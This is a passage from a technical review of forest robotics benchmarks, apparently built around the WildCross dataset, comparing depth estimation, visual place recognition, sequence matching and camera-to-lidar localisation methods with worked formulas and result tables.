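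Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when an image contains few cues to size. In one set of recordings, a robot arm filmed the same table twice along the same path, once empty and once with objects on it. Averaged over the eleven models and 371 pairs of images, the failure rate was 49% for the empty table and 30% with objects. The scale error was smaller with objects for ten of the models. But more visual detail did not always help. When printed posters covered a plain board, the models consistently placed it too close, typically at about half its true distance.

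The models often misjudged how far away the boards were but got their shapes almost perfectly right. After a scale correction, ten of the eleven models had an average δ1 of at least 0.976. A missing size cue could explain both these results and the shape errors in forests. If a single board fills the image and the model misjudges its distance, one factor corrects the whole depth map. A forest image contains many separate trunks, and if the model misjudges the distance to each by a different factor, no single factor can correct the map, so a shape error remains.

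All eleven models failed on 16 images. Two of these are everyday outdoor scenes in which most of the models misjudged the distance between trees in the foreground and buildings behind them.

Researchers could test the cue explanation on WildCross by scoring pixels near large jumps in depth separately from those on open ground or in the middle of a trunk. If missing cues cause the errors, a model should place whole trunks at the wrong distance but still estimate the ground's depth well. Errors confined to a thin band along the edges would suggest blurring or faulty depth labels. Researchers could use the hand-drawn class labels in WildScenes to separate trunks from ground and foliage.

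### Flicker between frames

All these scores evaluate each image separately, but a robot receives video. If the predicted depths jump from one frame to the next, stationary trees appear to move. At the WildCross rate of 15 images per second, a trunk that a model places at 10 m in one image and 11 m in the next seems to be moving away at 15 m/s, even though both predictions could pass the δ1 test.

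Knights and colleagues describe consistency over time as critical for robots, and WildCross has a depth map for every frame, so researchers could measure it. Neither they nor Hall and colleagues report a score for it, although the Knights and colleagues project page includes a video of fine-tuned predictions. One simple measure would be the change in the best scale factor between neighbouring frames:

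flicker = average of |ln s(t+1) − ln s(t)|,

where s(t) is the factor that best fits frame t to the lidar. A model that places everything 1.5 times too far away in every frame would score zero, because its error is steady. The measure would miss trunks that jump independently of each other. To catch those, one could follow individual lidar points from frame to frame and compare their predicted distances, allowing for the camera's movement.

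*Smartphone-based Circular Plot Sampling for Forest Inventory* (2026) describes a phone system for measuring trees that is designed to handle this problem. According to the paper, general video depth models may have an uncertain scale in forests and offsets that change between frames. The system therefore estimates a scale and an offset for selected frames while it reconstructs the camera's path, and gets the true size of the scene from a phone stand of known radius.

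### Newer models

WildCross scores do not appear to have been published for the strongest recent depth models. MoGe-3 had the lowest failure rate in Jiang and colleagues' tests on everyday scenes, at 7.7% with the true focal length, and most of its failures were errors of scale. *Depth Pro 2* (2026) describes a model designed to produce sharp depth maps that stay consistent over time, and reports that the model equals or beats the original Depth Pro on all 14 datasets in a single-image test. That test fits a scale and an offset to every frame, so it measures shape but not flicker or distance in metres.

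Neither result reliably predicts performance in forests, since Depth Anything 3 also recovered shapes almost perfectly in everyday scenes. In September 2026, Griffiths and colleagues still called depth prediction in forests under-explored. The WildCross images, labels and test code are public, so other groups could score both models on V-01 and K-01 without collecting new data.

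## Recognising a forest place from a single image

Place recognition depends on an image's descriptor keeping the details that distinguish one stretch of trail from another. Knights and colleagues tested NetVLAD, MixVPR, SALAD and BoQ on WildCross. All four methods were trained on street images, but they differ in their backbones and how they condense the backbone's features into a descriptor.

### From features to a descriptor

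NetVLAD, which Arandjelović, Gronat and colleagues introduced in *NetVLAD* (2015), groups features into clusters of similar visual patterns. For each cluster k it computes

V_k = Σ a_k(x_i) (x_i − c_k),

where x_i is the feature at position i in the image and c_k is the cluster's centre. The weight a_k(x_i) is near 1 if that centre is by far the closest and near 0 if another is much closer. Suppose each feature is a single number, the centres are 2 and 8, and an image has the features 3, 7 and 9. The first cluster records 3 − 2 = 1. The second records (7 − 8) + (9 − 8) = 0, because the two deviations cancel. The sum also ignores where in the image each feature appeared.

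Arandjelović and colleagues trained a place-recognition network on Street View images of the same places at different times. They report that it learned to focus on façades and the skyline. They also note that such images can teach a network either to ignore vegetation or to represent it the same way across seasons. A network that learned to ignore vegetation would have few features left for recognising a place in a forest.

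MixVPR preserves more of the layout. Ali-bey, Chaib-draa and Giguère (2023), in *MixVPR*, treat the backbone's output as a stack of maps, each showing how strongly one pattern appears at every point of a 20 × 20 grid. They turn each map into a list X of 400 numbers and update it four times with

X ← W₂ σ(W₁X) + X,

where W₁ and W₂ are learned weights and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each new value can draw on all 400 positions, so the descriptor can reflect where a pattern appears as well as how often. Two further steps shrink the stack to 4,096 numbers.

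SALAD returns to clusters but adds a "dustbin" for uninformative parts of the image, such as sky. In *Optimal Transport Aggregation for Visual Place Recognition* (2023), Izquierdo and Civera give each image patch one unit of weight to distribute. Each of the 64 clusters receives exactly one unit, and the dustbin receives the rest. At the image size they tested, there are 23 × 23 = 529 patches, so the dustbin receives 465 units, or 88% of the weight. The patches that contribute to the clusters instead depend on scores that the network learned from city images.

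BoQ (Bag-of-Queries) learns 64 search patterns in each of its blocks and uses the same patterns for every image. It compares each pattern with every part of the image and computes a weighted average of the features, with the most weight on the parts that match best (Ali-bey, Chaib-draa and Giguère, *BoQ*, 2024). A model trained on streets therefore searches a forest image for the features that were useful on streets, until fine-tuning changes the patterns.

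MixVPR uses an older convolutional network as its backbone, while SALAD and the stronger version of BoQ use DINOv2 and retrain its last few layers, so differences between their scores can come from the backbone as well as the descriptor.

### The rules of the test

In testing, a match counts as correct if the two images were taken within 25 m of each other. In the training data, matching pairs are at most 5 m apart and differ by at most 15° in viewing direction, while non-matching pairs are more than 50 m apart. Two images taken from the same spot but facing opposite ways fit neither category, so fine-tuning doesn't directly teach the model whether they match.

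Knights and colleagues tested each method in two settings. Within a walk, the model has to recognise a place the walker passed earlier on the same walk, as a robot does in loop closure. Between walks, the queries come from a held-out walk and the database from the other walks in the same forest, so the light and season also change.

| Recall@1 (%) | Between walks, zero-shot | Between walks, fine-tuned | Within a walk, zero-shot | Within a walk, fine-tuned |
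|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetVLAD | 21.0 | 55.6 | 39.3 | 58.8 |
| MixVPR | 44.9 | 57.8 | 46.9 | 58.7 |
| SALAD | 49.4 | 61.4 | 45.9 | 61.8 |
| BoQ | 53.8 | 61.9 | 46.2 | 63.2 |

These figures come from the tables in the WildCross paper. The paper's text gives different averages for the fine-tuned BoQ, 61.44% between walks and 64.45% within them, but Hall and colleagues later used the table values in their text too.

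Fine-tuning on forest images improves every method, and the weakest improves most. In matching between walks, NetVLAD gains 35 percentage points and BoQ only 8. Fine-tuning also narrows the spread of scores from 33 points to 6. The four methods differ in design but all end up at around 60%, probably because they share a limit, such as too little training data or queries that no method can match.

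When the fine-tuned BoQ matches images between walks, allowing five candidates instead of one raises its score only from 61.9% to 66.2%. This small gain is weak evidence that near misses are rare, because the database has an image about every 7 cm and the top five may be nearly identical pictures of one wrong place.

### Where the averages hide the failures

The within-walk averages combine very different results. The table shows how many images on each walk revisit an earlier place, along with BoQ's Recall@1.

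| Walk | Revisiting images | BoQ zero-shot (%) | BoQ fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-01 | 10,600 | 54.7 | 70.2 |
| V-02 | 8,300 | 48.2 | 72.8 |
| V-03 | 8,700 | 11.6 | 28.7 |
| V-04 | 8,000 | 46.7 | 62.4 |
| K-01 | 5,600 | 81.0 | 87.6 |
| K-02 | 6,600 | 45.1 | 90.8 |
| K-03 | 38,400 | 26.6 | 32.3 |
| K-04 | 9,300 | 55.4 | 60.5 |

On K-01 and K-02, fine-tuned BoQ comes close to its city scores, so single forest images can contain enough information to identify a place. However, both results come from revisits on the same day, so they do not test whether the model can recognise a place after the season changes.

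BoQ's 28.7% is the highest fine-tuned score on V-03. On K-03, SALAD scores 34.1%, slightly ahead of BoQ. The published average counts all eight walks equally, although K-03 has 40% of the revisiting images. If every revisiting image counted equally, BoQ's fine-tuned average would fall from 63% to about 52%.

### Revisits from the opposite direction

Knights and colleagues attribute the low scores on V-03 and K-03 to reverse revisits, which are most frequent on those walks. They also found that scores between walks drop sharply when the query or the database comes from V-02 or K-02, the reverse walks. Each forest has four walks, which give twelve ordered pairs of query and database, and six of those pairs include the reverse walk.

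The camera's field of view explains much of the difficulty. Two 95° views from the same spot in opposite directions do not overlap, with a gap of 85° on each side. The 25 m rule still treats them as a correct match, so the test can count a miss where no method using a single forward-facing camera could have found a match.

A reverse revisit may still be recognisable if both images show the same trees. Suppose the earlier image was taken 20 m along the trail, with the camera facing the query camera's position. Both cameras see the trunks between them. A trunk halfway along and 2 m to the side of the trail appears 11° to the right of centre in one image and 11° to the left in the other. The images show opposite sides of the trunk, usually in different light, and the trunks appear in reverse order from left to right. To match the images, a model would have to recognise a group of trees from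 the opposite side.

Researchers knew of this problem well before the current models. *Don't Look Back* (2018) notes that the geometric relations within a front view do not match those within a rear view. According to *LoST?* (2018), human drivers can recognise a road the first time they travel it in reverse, but most engineered systems avoid the problem by using panoramic cameras or lidar. In WildCross, the best lidar model reaches 83% on V-03, but no lidar model exceeds 58% on K-03.

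Opposite views are easier to match when both images show the same surfaces. Keetha and colleagues tested AnyLoc in a hospital corridor, with database and query images taken facing opposite directions, and it matched 65% of queries correctly. Unlike corridor walls, which look much the same from either direction, a tree trunk may look different from the other side.

Training might teach a model to recognise shared trees from behind, but the 15° rule excludes the examples it would need. Training cannot help where the images share nothing. The published results do not separate these two causes of the low score on V-03, since they give the number of revisits on each walk but not how many were in reverse. Anyone could count the reverse revisits using the camera poses in the dataset, then score each group of queries separately.

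*Where is your place, Visual Place Recognition?* (Garg, Fischer and Milford, 2021) defines the task by visual overlap, as Schubert and colleagues do. Under that definition, failing to pair two images that share no content would not be an error.

### What the difference from city scores measures

Knights and colleagues compare the forest results with city benchmarks on which BoQ exceeds 90%. Ali-bey and colleagues' BoQ paper gives the exact figures for the DINOv2 version:

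| Benchmark | Scenes | BoQ Recall@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | Street View images of Pittsburgh | 93.7 |
| Pitts250k | A larger set from the same city | 96.6 |
| MSLS validation | Mapillary street sequences | 93.8 |
| MSLS challenge | Mapillary street sequences, with withheld answers | 79.0 |
| Nordland | Norwegian railway, winter queries and summer database | 90.6 |

The gap between BoQ's city and forest scores depends on the city benchmark. Its zero-shot score of 53.8% for matching images between forest walks is 40 points below its score on the MSLS validation set, but only 25 points below its score on the MSLS challenge set. Training on forest images raises the forest score by 8 points.

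The city benchmark Pitts30k has 24 images of each place, covering 12 compass directions, so a query has a good chance of matching a database image that faces the same way. The Mapillary database often shows a road in only one direction, and *MegaLoc* (Berton and Masone, 2025) reports that its model fails on queries that face the other way. The paper considers this easy to fix by collecting images in several directions. But a robot returning along a trail for the first time has only the images from its outward trip, which face the other way.

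For the Mapillary data, Lu and colleagues count a match as correct only if the positions are within 25 m and the headings agree within 40°. The heading requirement can change a score considerably. Suppose a forest test has 100 queries, 50 of which have a database image facing the same way, while the other 50 have only opposite views. If a model finds 45 of the first 50 and none of the others, its Recall@1 is 45% under the 25 m rule alone. With the heading requirement, the other 50 queries have no correct match and are excluded, so the same model scores 90%.

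The difference between city and forest scores therefore reflects the camera, the routes and the match rule as well as the training data.

Nordland helps isolate the effect of scenery because the train always faces the same way. BoQ, trained only on street images, scores 90.6% at matching snowy queries to a summer database, where a match within ten frames counts as correct. Unfamiliar natural scenery alone evidently does not make the model fail when the viewpoint stays fixed, though a camera on rails is much more controlled than one carried by hand along a trail.

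City-trained models also vary widely in performance. Ali-bey and colleagues report in the MixVPR paper that the original NetVLAD scored 4.1% on a stricter version of the Nordland test. When they retrained it on the street images of GSV-Cities with a ResNet-50 backbone, it scored 32.6%, and MixVPR scored 58.4% with the same data and backbone. Better methods and more varied city images can therefore improve results on natural scenery, even when the models have not trained on natural images.

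### Three descriptors without forest training

In November 2026, Matheson and colleagues compared three released models on WildCross with no fine-tuning, using walk 01 in each forest as the database. They chose models with contrasting designs:

- MegaLoc combines a DINOv2 backbone with SALAD's descriptor, trained on a mixture of street, indoor and tourist images.
- CosPlace averages the features in a way that favours strong responses. Berton, Masone and Caputo (2022), in *Rethinking Visual Geo-localization for Large-Scale Applications*, trained it to classify images of San Francisco by place.
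- AnyLoc groups DINOv2 features into clusters, with no training for place recognition.

The scores below are averages over walks 03 and 04, which mostly follow the reference route's direction.

| Model | Venman, Recall@1 (%) | Venman, recall at 100% precision (%) | Karawatha, Recall@1 (%) | Karawatha, recall at 100% precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaLoc | 79.0 | 40.7 | 59.7 | 7.3 |
| CosPlace | 58.7 | 12.3 | 40.5 | 1.8 |
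| AnyLoc | 41.7 | 2.1 | 27.6 | 0.5 |

Matheson and colleagues then broke down MegaLoc's Recall@1 by walk:

| Query walk | Venman (%) | Karawatha (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 02, reverse, same day | 38.0 | 15.4 |
| 03, extended route, 6 months later | 70.4 | 46.6 |
| 04, repeat, 14 months later | 87.5 | 72.9 |

This is the clearest evidence that direction of travel matters more than time. The model, forest and database are the same in each column. Reversing direction on the same day reduces recognition performance far more than walking the same way 14 months later.

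MegaLoc's 87.5% on V-04 is also not far below its city scores of 91.0% on the MSLS validation set and 94.1% on Pitts30k. If a lack of forest images in training were the main problem, the model should have done much worse on this walk.

However, the forest test is much smaller. Matheson and colleagues kept only about 300 images per walk, spaced roughly evenly, while Pitts30k has 10,000 database images and the MSLS validation set almost 19,000. A smaller database contains fewer similar images that the model could mistake for the right one. A random guess would be right for about 4% of the Venman queries. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of Knights and colleagues, and Matheson and colleagues warn that a denser database might be harder.

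The spacing of the images may also explain part of the difference between the forests. K-01 is almost twice as long as V-01, so its images are about 17 m apart instead of 9 m. A Karawatha query therefore has fewer correct images to find, and the nearest one is usually farther away.

MegaLoc missed 34 of the 271 queries on V-04. In most of these cases, either an image of another place framed the trail in much the same way, or glare or a changed viewpoint had altered the correct place's descriptor. On K-04, MegaLoc's Recall@1 was 72.9%, but its recall at 100% precision was only 10.2%.

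### Why AnyLoc came last

AnyLoc's result is surprising because its developers designed it for surroundings unlike city streets. Berton and Masone even expected it to have an advantage over MegaLoc in forests and caves. They based this on the results of Keetha and colleagues, whose "unstructured" tests did not include a forest:

| Test | AnyLoc, Recall@1 (%) | CosPlace, Recall@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
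| Hospital corridor, opposite direction | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Cave, opposite direction | 61.6 | 24.1 |
| Drone images against a satellite map | 76.1 | 0 |
| The same drone images, rotated to align with the map | 85.9 | 91.6 |
| Aerial images over a 100 km route | 66.7 | 8.1 |
| Sea floor | 34.6 | 20.8 |
| Average | 65.0 | 29.3 |

In the two drone tests, CosPlace found no correct matches when the images had different orientations, but it did better than AnyLoc when they were aligned. AnyLoc's advantage in these tests therefore came from tolerating a changed viewpoint, not from handling unfamiliar scenery better. Matheson and colleagues left the reverse walks out of their comparison because all three models did poorly on them, but this also removed the condition that might have favoured AnyLoc.

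Some of the original tests were also small. The cave route was only 102 m long, and a match within 8 m counted as correct, so a random guess would have succeeded about 15% of the time. These results show that AnyLoc can work in several unusual settings, but they are not strong evidence that it can tell apart hundreds of similar places along a forest trail.

The models rank in the same order in the forest as on the MSLS validation set, where MegaLoc scored 91.0%, CosPlace 85.0% and AnyLoc 58.7%. Almost all the images in that set face forward along a road. The forest images also face forward along a path, and many places share the same basic composition. AnyLoc may struggle with this kind of image in both cities and forests.

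The way AnyLoc builds its descriptors may be one reason. Keetha and colleagues found that it assigns vegetation to the same cluster across different places. That helps to match a tree-lined street in changing light, but in a forest it could put most of the image in a few clusters, where many of the features' deviations from the cluster centre would cancel when summed. MegaLoc, by contrast, was trained partly on groups of street images chosen because they look alike but show different places. This training may also help it tell similar places on a trail apart.

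MegaLoc and AnyLoc both build on DINOv2, but MegaLoc adds a part trained largely on city images, and it does far better in the forest than AnyLoc, which has no such part. This counts against one version of the correctable-output explanation, in which the general features are good enough and the city-trained part causes the failure. City training may still be worse than forest training, but here it is better than no training for the task.

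The choice of cluster centres could explain some of AnyLoc's deficit. In Keetha and colleagues' aerial tests, Recall@1 was 56.4% with centres computed from indoor and urban images and 76.2% with centres from aerial images. When describing their baselines, Matheson and colleagues do not specify which centres they used. If those centres were unsuitable, and forest centres also raised Recall@1 by about 20 points, AnyLoc would overtake CosPlace in both forests but still trail MegaLoc by 17 points at Venman and 12 at Karawatha.

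## Adding sequences, language or geometry to place recognition

MegaLoc did far better on the 14-month repeat of the Venman route than on the same-day walk in the opposite direction. Matheson and colleagues then added information to see what a single descriptor lacks. Preceding images can show things that are absent from the current one. A caption or a list of objects comes from the current image alone, so it can help only by capturing something the descriptor missed. These tests used the same small sample of images as their single-image comparison, again with no forest training.

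### Following a path through the similarities

Score-space sequence matching starts from a table S that holds the similarity of every database image i to every query image j. If a robot is retracing a route, the images before the query should also resemble the images before the correct match. A lookalike elsewhere in the forest usually resembles only one image of the sequence. The method, which follows Milford and Wyeth's *SeqSLAM* of 2012, therefore replaces each similarity with an average along a path through the table:

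S′(i, j) = max over v of (1/L) Σ S(i − [vk], j − k), for k = 0, 1, …, L − 1.

L is the number of images in the sequence, here five, and the square brackets mean rounding to the nearest whole number. The slope v is the number of database images the path advances for each query image. It is 1 if both walks have the same spacing between images, 2 if the query images are twice as far apart, and negative if the robot is travelling the other way. The method tries several slopes in both directions and keeps the highest average.

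Suppose the similarities along the best path to two database images are as follows:

| | 4 images earlier | 3 earlier | 2 earlier | 1 earlier | Current image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct place | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Lookalike | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Matching the current image alone would select the lookalike, but averaging the match scores over the sequence selects the correct place. The sequence must be long enough to outweigh the false match, and in *SeqNet*, Garg and Milford (2021) identify this dependence on sequence length as a weakness of score-based matching.

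### Averaging the descriptors instead

Before computing any similarities, the second method replaces each image's descriptor with the mean of that descriptor and those of the four preceding images, rescaled to length 1. Apart from the rescaling, the similarity of two such means is the average similarity over all 25 pairings of five database images with five query images, so the order of the images within each group makes no difference.

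The table gives Recall@1, followed by recall at 100% precision, both in per cent.

| Query walk | Single image | Averaged descriptors | Score-space matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-02, reverse | 38.0 / 19.5 | 45.5 / 14.5 | 43.8 / 24.9 |
| V-03, extended route | 70.4 / 30.5 | 68.1 / 19.9 | 75.7 / 55.3 |
| V-04, 14 months later | 87.5 / 50.9 | 91.5 / 36.5 | 94.1 / 71.6 |
| K-02, reverse | 15.4 / 0.4 | 26.2 / 0.4 | 19.9 / 0.4 |
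| K-03, extended route | 46.6 / 4.5 | 44.8 / 0.0 | 71.0 / 27.1 |
| K-04, 14 months later | 72.9 / 10.2 | 76.3 / 6.4 | 87.8 / 62.4 |

On V-04, both methods raise Recall@1. Score-space matching also raises recall at 100% precision by about 21 percentage points, while averaging lowers it by 14 points. On K-04, score-space matching lets a robot accept six times as many matches without accepting a false one.

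Matheson and colleagues explain that averaging pulls descriptors towards their local mean, so similar places become harder to tell apart. Suppose, for example, that each descriptor has a part common to the whole forest and a part specific to the image. The common part contributes 0.7 to any similarity, and the specific part contributes up to 0.3. If two images of the same place share half of the specific part, their similarity is 0.85, while images of different places score 0.70. When the method averages five images whose specific parts differ, those parts largely cancel and their contribution falls to a fifth, or 0.06. After rescaling, images of the same place score (0.70 + 0.03)/0.76 = 0.96 and images of different places score 0.70/0.76 = 0.92, so the margin shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04.

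The correct place still ranks first, so Recall@1 doesn't fall. The other score falls because it compares matches from different stretches of trail. Where five successive images look almost the same, averaging changes nothing, and a true match still scores 0.85. A false match on the varied stretch now scores higher, at 0.92. Before averaging, a threshold of 0.8 would have separated true from false matches on both stretches.

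Averaging reduced Recall@1 only on the extended routes, perhaps mainly because their detours mix images of unfamiliar trail into the average. Matheson and colleagues attribute the drop to spacing, because each V-03 query image advances as far as 1.64 database images. But the mismatch is larger on K-04, where each query image advances as far as 0.54 database images, and averaging helped there.

Averaging had the higher Recall@1 on the reverse walks, possibly because each average covers the approach to a place. Some of the 25 pairings may therefore come from cameras that faced each other and saw the same trees.

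The sequence length of five images was chosen by testing lengths from 1 to 40 on the Venman walks. Longer sequences worsened results on V-03 and V-04 because more of them included a point where the walker left or rejoined the reference route. The gains on the extended and repeat walks were even larger in Karawatha, so choosing the length on Venman doesn't explain them. On the 14-month repeats, a robot has to travel about 40 m of trail before it has a full sequence of five images.

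These results count against the training-data explanation for revisits in the same direction, because a model without forest training reached 94.1% once it had four more images. They fit the idea that one forest image often lacks enough information, although averaging similarities would also reduce random errors from a poor descriptor. For reverse revisits, the extra images left most of the problem unsolved. On K-02, the robot could still accept only 0.4% of queries without a false match.

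Matheson and colleagues avoided sequence methods that need training because they had so little forest data that a good score might come from memorising places. Their result for averaging therefore doesn't rule out a learned alternative. Garg and Milford trained a small network to combine successive descriptors, and it did better than plain averaging at matching night images to day images when trained in one city and tested in another.

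### Captions and second looks

A system can recognize places by comparing captions instead of images. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, describes each image once, and the system finds the database caption most similar to the query's. Matheson and colleagues tested two such models, three caption formats ranging from a list of 15 tags to an eight-section essay, and eight measures of text similarity. The best combination reached a Recall@1 of 22.1% on V-04, where guessing would give 4.0%. It used essays written by GPT-5.6 Sol and a measure that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

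The captions were the problem, because by three of the measures, two captions of the same place were at most 1.09 times as similar as captions of different places. A captioning model can name more in city images. *LaVPR* (Idan, Badur and colleagues, 2026) added over 650,000 descriptions to existing place recognition datasets. One description mentions a house number, the name on a shop window and a cheese shop's yellow awning. Adding such text to NetVLAD's image descriptor tripled its Recall@1 on a test with very long gaps between visits. But even in cities, the relative gain stayed below 7% for models built on DINOv2.

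Idan and colleagues added text to the image descriptor, while the forest test used text alone, so we still don't know whether captions would improve MegaLoc in a forest. The poor text-only result is also weak evidence that forest images lack information, because MegaLoc identified 87.5% of the same queries from the images, using information that the captions mostly left out.

Reranking uses the same images but checks some matches again. A filter flags queries whose matches seem unreliable, and a vision-language model compares each flagged query with the top candidates. The best version, with Qwen3-VL 32B, corrected ten of MegaLoc's errors on V-04 but replaced three correct matches with wrong ones. Recall@1 rose from 87.5% to 90.0%, a change that is not statistically significant (p = 0.092), but recall at 100% precision fell from 50.9% to 39.9%.

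Most of the uncorrected errors were due to the filter and shortlist, before Qwen3-VL saw any images. MegaLoc made 34 errors, of which the filter flagged 30. The shortlist contained a correct image for only 15 of those 30, and Qwen3-VL chose it for ten. Even a perfect reranker with these shortlists would have reached 93.0%, less than the 94.1% from score-space matching. Extending the shortlist to ten candidates for every flagged query would raise the maximum only to 95.2%.

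A conventional check that matches small details between two images matched Qwen3-VL's 90.0% and slightly raised recall at 100% precision, to 53.5%. The two methods chose the same top match for only 20 of the 52 reranked queries, so they seem to use partly different evidence. Their corrections suggest that, for a few queries, the images contained enough information to identify the place but MegaLoc's descriptor did not capture it.

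### Objects and tree trunks

A scene graph describes an image as a set of objects and the relations between them. Matheson and colleagues prompted a detector with 18 forest terms, such as trunk, canopy and fallen log, and kept the 12 most confident detections in each image. They recorded each object's appearance, its position and whether it was inside, near or to one side of the others.

On V-04, Recall@1 was 11.6% with the layout alone, 22.6% with the best descriptor based on the objects' appearance, and 24.0% with all the descriptors combined. On the reverse walk, the combination fell only to 21.2%, while MegaLoc dropped from 87.5% to 38.0%. Matheson and colleagues suggest that scene graphs could complement MegaLoc there, but they did not test the two together.

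They also used the outlines of image regions to rerank MegaLoc's top ten candidates. This required warping one image onto the other as if the scene were flat, but a forest has trunks at many distances. The method found no valid alignment for a third of the pairs, and Recall@1 on V-04 fell to 69.4%.

The trunk maps avoid the flat-scene assumption by recording where each tree stands on the ground, in metres. One model outlines the trunks, and Depth Anything 3 estimates their distances from a window of eight images. Each map gives the position and diameter of about 30 trunks within 25 m. One method compares two maps by pairing up individual trunks and looking for the rotation, shift and change of scale that best align them. The other draws each map's trunks on a grid, blurs the grids and compares them.

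The grid method reached 15.1% on V-04 and the alignment method 5.9%, compared with 4.0% for guessing. Matheson and colleagues measured the error in trunk position by using the recorded camera poses to lay each query map over the map of its correct match. The median error was 2.09 m, and it was nearly as large when the cameras were less than 5 m apart, so a changed viewpoint was not the main cause. With an error that large, the nearest trunk in the other map may be a different tree.

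When lidar depth replaced estimated depth, alignment improved to 7.8%, but the grid method fell to 5.9%, perhaps because its blur worked better with the larger errors in estimated depth. Correcting scale or even shape errors in the depth maps would therefore not be enough to make this method work. Missed or merged trunks, a tilted camera and repeated layouts could still cause mismatches.

Repeated layouts are unlikely to be the whole reason. *TreeLoc++* also matches trunk positions and diameters without training, and it achieved a Recall@1 of 89.6% between the Venman walks and 72.8% between the Karawatha walks. It counted a match as correct only within 5 m, compared with 25 m in the camera tests. (Its recall at 100% precision is higher than its Recall@1, so that score must have a different definition and isn't comparable with the others here.)

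The lidar method covers a much larger area because it uses the recorded poses to align many scans into a map 60 m square. A camera with a 95° field of view and a 25 m range limit covers at most about a seventh of that area, and nearer trunks hide some of those behind them. Trunk layouts can evidently identify places in these forests, but a single forward view may show too little of the layout.

Camera tilt probably explains only a small part of the difference. *TreeLoc* (2026), the first version of the lidar method, tested levelling each map using the direction of its trunks. Within V-04, Recall@1 was 89.0% with levelling and 82.5% without it. Leaving trunk diameter out of the first stage of the search reduced Recall@1 to 82.2%.

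### Adding estimated depth to the image features

Nedov and colleagues used geometry to adjust an image descriptor instead of replacing it. Their method, Depth-Aware Distillation, starts from SALAD with a DINOv2 backbone. Depth Anything V2, which they had tuned on forest lidar, estimates a depth map for each image. A small network converts the map into tokens, lists of numbers that match the backbone's tokens in size and position. For each channel c, meaning each position in these lists, the method computes

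x_c = a_c + α_c g_c,

where a_c comes from the image, g_c from the depth map, and α_c is a learned gate. Every gate starts at 0.01. If a_c is 0.5 and g_c is 2, the result is 0.52, so the depth initially changes very little. If training raises the gate to 0.3, the result is 1.1. Each channel has its own gate, which applies to every patch of the image.

Before this step, the method subtracts each depth map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so an error in overall scale, which multiplies every depth by the same factor, doesn't affect the result. The gain in place recognition must therefore come from the shape of the depth map, not from distances in metres.

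Training has two stages of 20 passes through the data. In the first, the image model stays fixed while the depth network and the gates learn. The training objective is

L = L_retrieval + 0.05 (1 − s),

where L_retrieval is lower when images of the same place have similar descriptors and images of different places do not. The second term uses s, the cosine similarity between the new descriptor and that of a frozen model without depth. It discourages the new descriptor from drifting too far from the old one. The second stage drops this term and fixes the depth network. The gates continue to learn, along with the last two blocks of the backbone and the part that forms the descriptor.

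Between walks, Recall@1 rose from 61.4% for SALAD without depth to 66.4%. Within a walk, it rose from 61.8% to 65.3%. The four largest gains between walks were as follows:

| Query walk | Database walk | Gain in Recall@1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| K-04 | K-02, reverse | 13.1 |
| K-04 | K-03 | 10.2 |
| V-04 | V-02, reverse | 9.4 |
| K-02, reverse | K-01 | 9.1 |

Depth did not reliably improve results within the walks with the most reverse revisits. Recall@1 rose from 23.3% to 36.5% on V-03 but fell from 34.1% to 33.9% on K-03.

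Nedov and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method:

| Version | Within a walk, Recall@1 (%) | Between walks, Recall@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| SALAD without depth | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| First training stage only | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| All parts trained together from the start | 61.1 | 59.8 |
| One gate for all channels | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Adding depth does not automatically improve place recognition. When all parts were trained together from the start, the model did worse than SALAD without depth, both within and between walks. The first stage alone improved results between walks but worsened them within walks.

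The size of the gain is uncertain because Nedov and colleagues do not describe how they trained the SALAD model they used for comparison, and its scores are identical to those that Knights and colleagues published. When training their own model, they randomly mirrored images, blurred them and hid patches. If SALAD was trained without these changes, some of the improvement may come from them. Mirroring could help with reverse revisits even without depth, because a view from the other side also shows the trees in reversed left-to-right order.

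The depth model may also have had an advantage. Nedov and colleagues tuned it with the WildCross depth protocol, whose training data include V-02 and walks 03 and 04 in both forests. If they kept that split, the model had already trained on lidar depth for many of the query images. This overlap can't easily explain the 9.1-point gain for K-02 queries against K-01, because neither walk is in the training set.

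### Why the two uses of geometry differ

The trunk maps discard appearance and reduce each view to about 30 positions, many of them wrong by 2 m or more. Depth-Aware Distillation keeps the image features and adds depth at every patch, including the trail, the ground and the undergrowth. It also learns which parts of the depth map help tell these places apart, whereas the trunk maps use fixed rules. An error in one trunk's position can spoil an alignment of trunks but changes only a few of the patches that contribute to a learned descriptor.

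The baselines differ too. Nedov and colleagues compared their method with a forest-trained model on the full set of images, while Matheson and colleagues compared theirs with the released MegaLoc on a small sample. Estimated depth could therefore help when combined with appearance, even if it is nearly useless on its own.

Depth-Aware Distillation gets its depth maps from the same images that SALAD receives, so its success counts against a strong version of the missing-information explanation, unless differences in training account for the whole gain. It also weakens the claim that forest training alone is enough, since SALAD had already trained on these forests and results still improved when the method changed.

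It is harder to tell how much of the benefit depends on forest training, because both the depth model and the place recognition model were trained on data from walks through the test forests. Running the method with depth estimates from the released Depth Anything V2 would show whether the depth model needs training on forest data.

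## Matching camera images to lidar maps

After one machine maps a forest with lidar, later robots that carry only a camera can locate themselves in that map instead of estimating all the geometry from their own images. Cameras are lighter and cheaper than lidars and use less power, so this would make repeated work in the same forest much easier. However, the robot has to compare a photograph with a cloud of 3D points, which is difficult.

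### How LIP-Loc compares an image with a scan

Knights and colleagues tested the method from *LIP-Loc* (Puligilla, Omama and colleagues, 2023) on WildCross. The method adapts a technique for matching pictures with text. It turns each lidar scan into a range image, a panorama in which every pixel records the distance in one direction. It crops the panorama to the camera's horizontal field of view and drops points more than 50 m away, which a camera may not resolve well. One network then turns the photograph into a descriptor, and a second network turns the range image into a descriptor of the same length, so the usual similarity search can compare the two.

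The two networks learn together from batches of 32 pairs, each consisting of an image and a scan recorded at the same moment. Comparing every image with every scan gives 1,024 similarities, of which 32 belong to true pairs and 992 to wrong ones. If v_i is the descriptor of image i and w_j that of scan j, the loss for image i is

L_i = −ln [ exp(v_i · w_i) / Σ_j exp(v_i · w_j) ],

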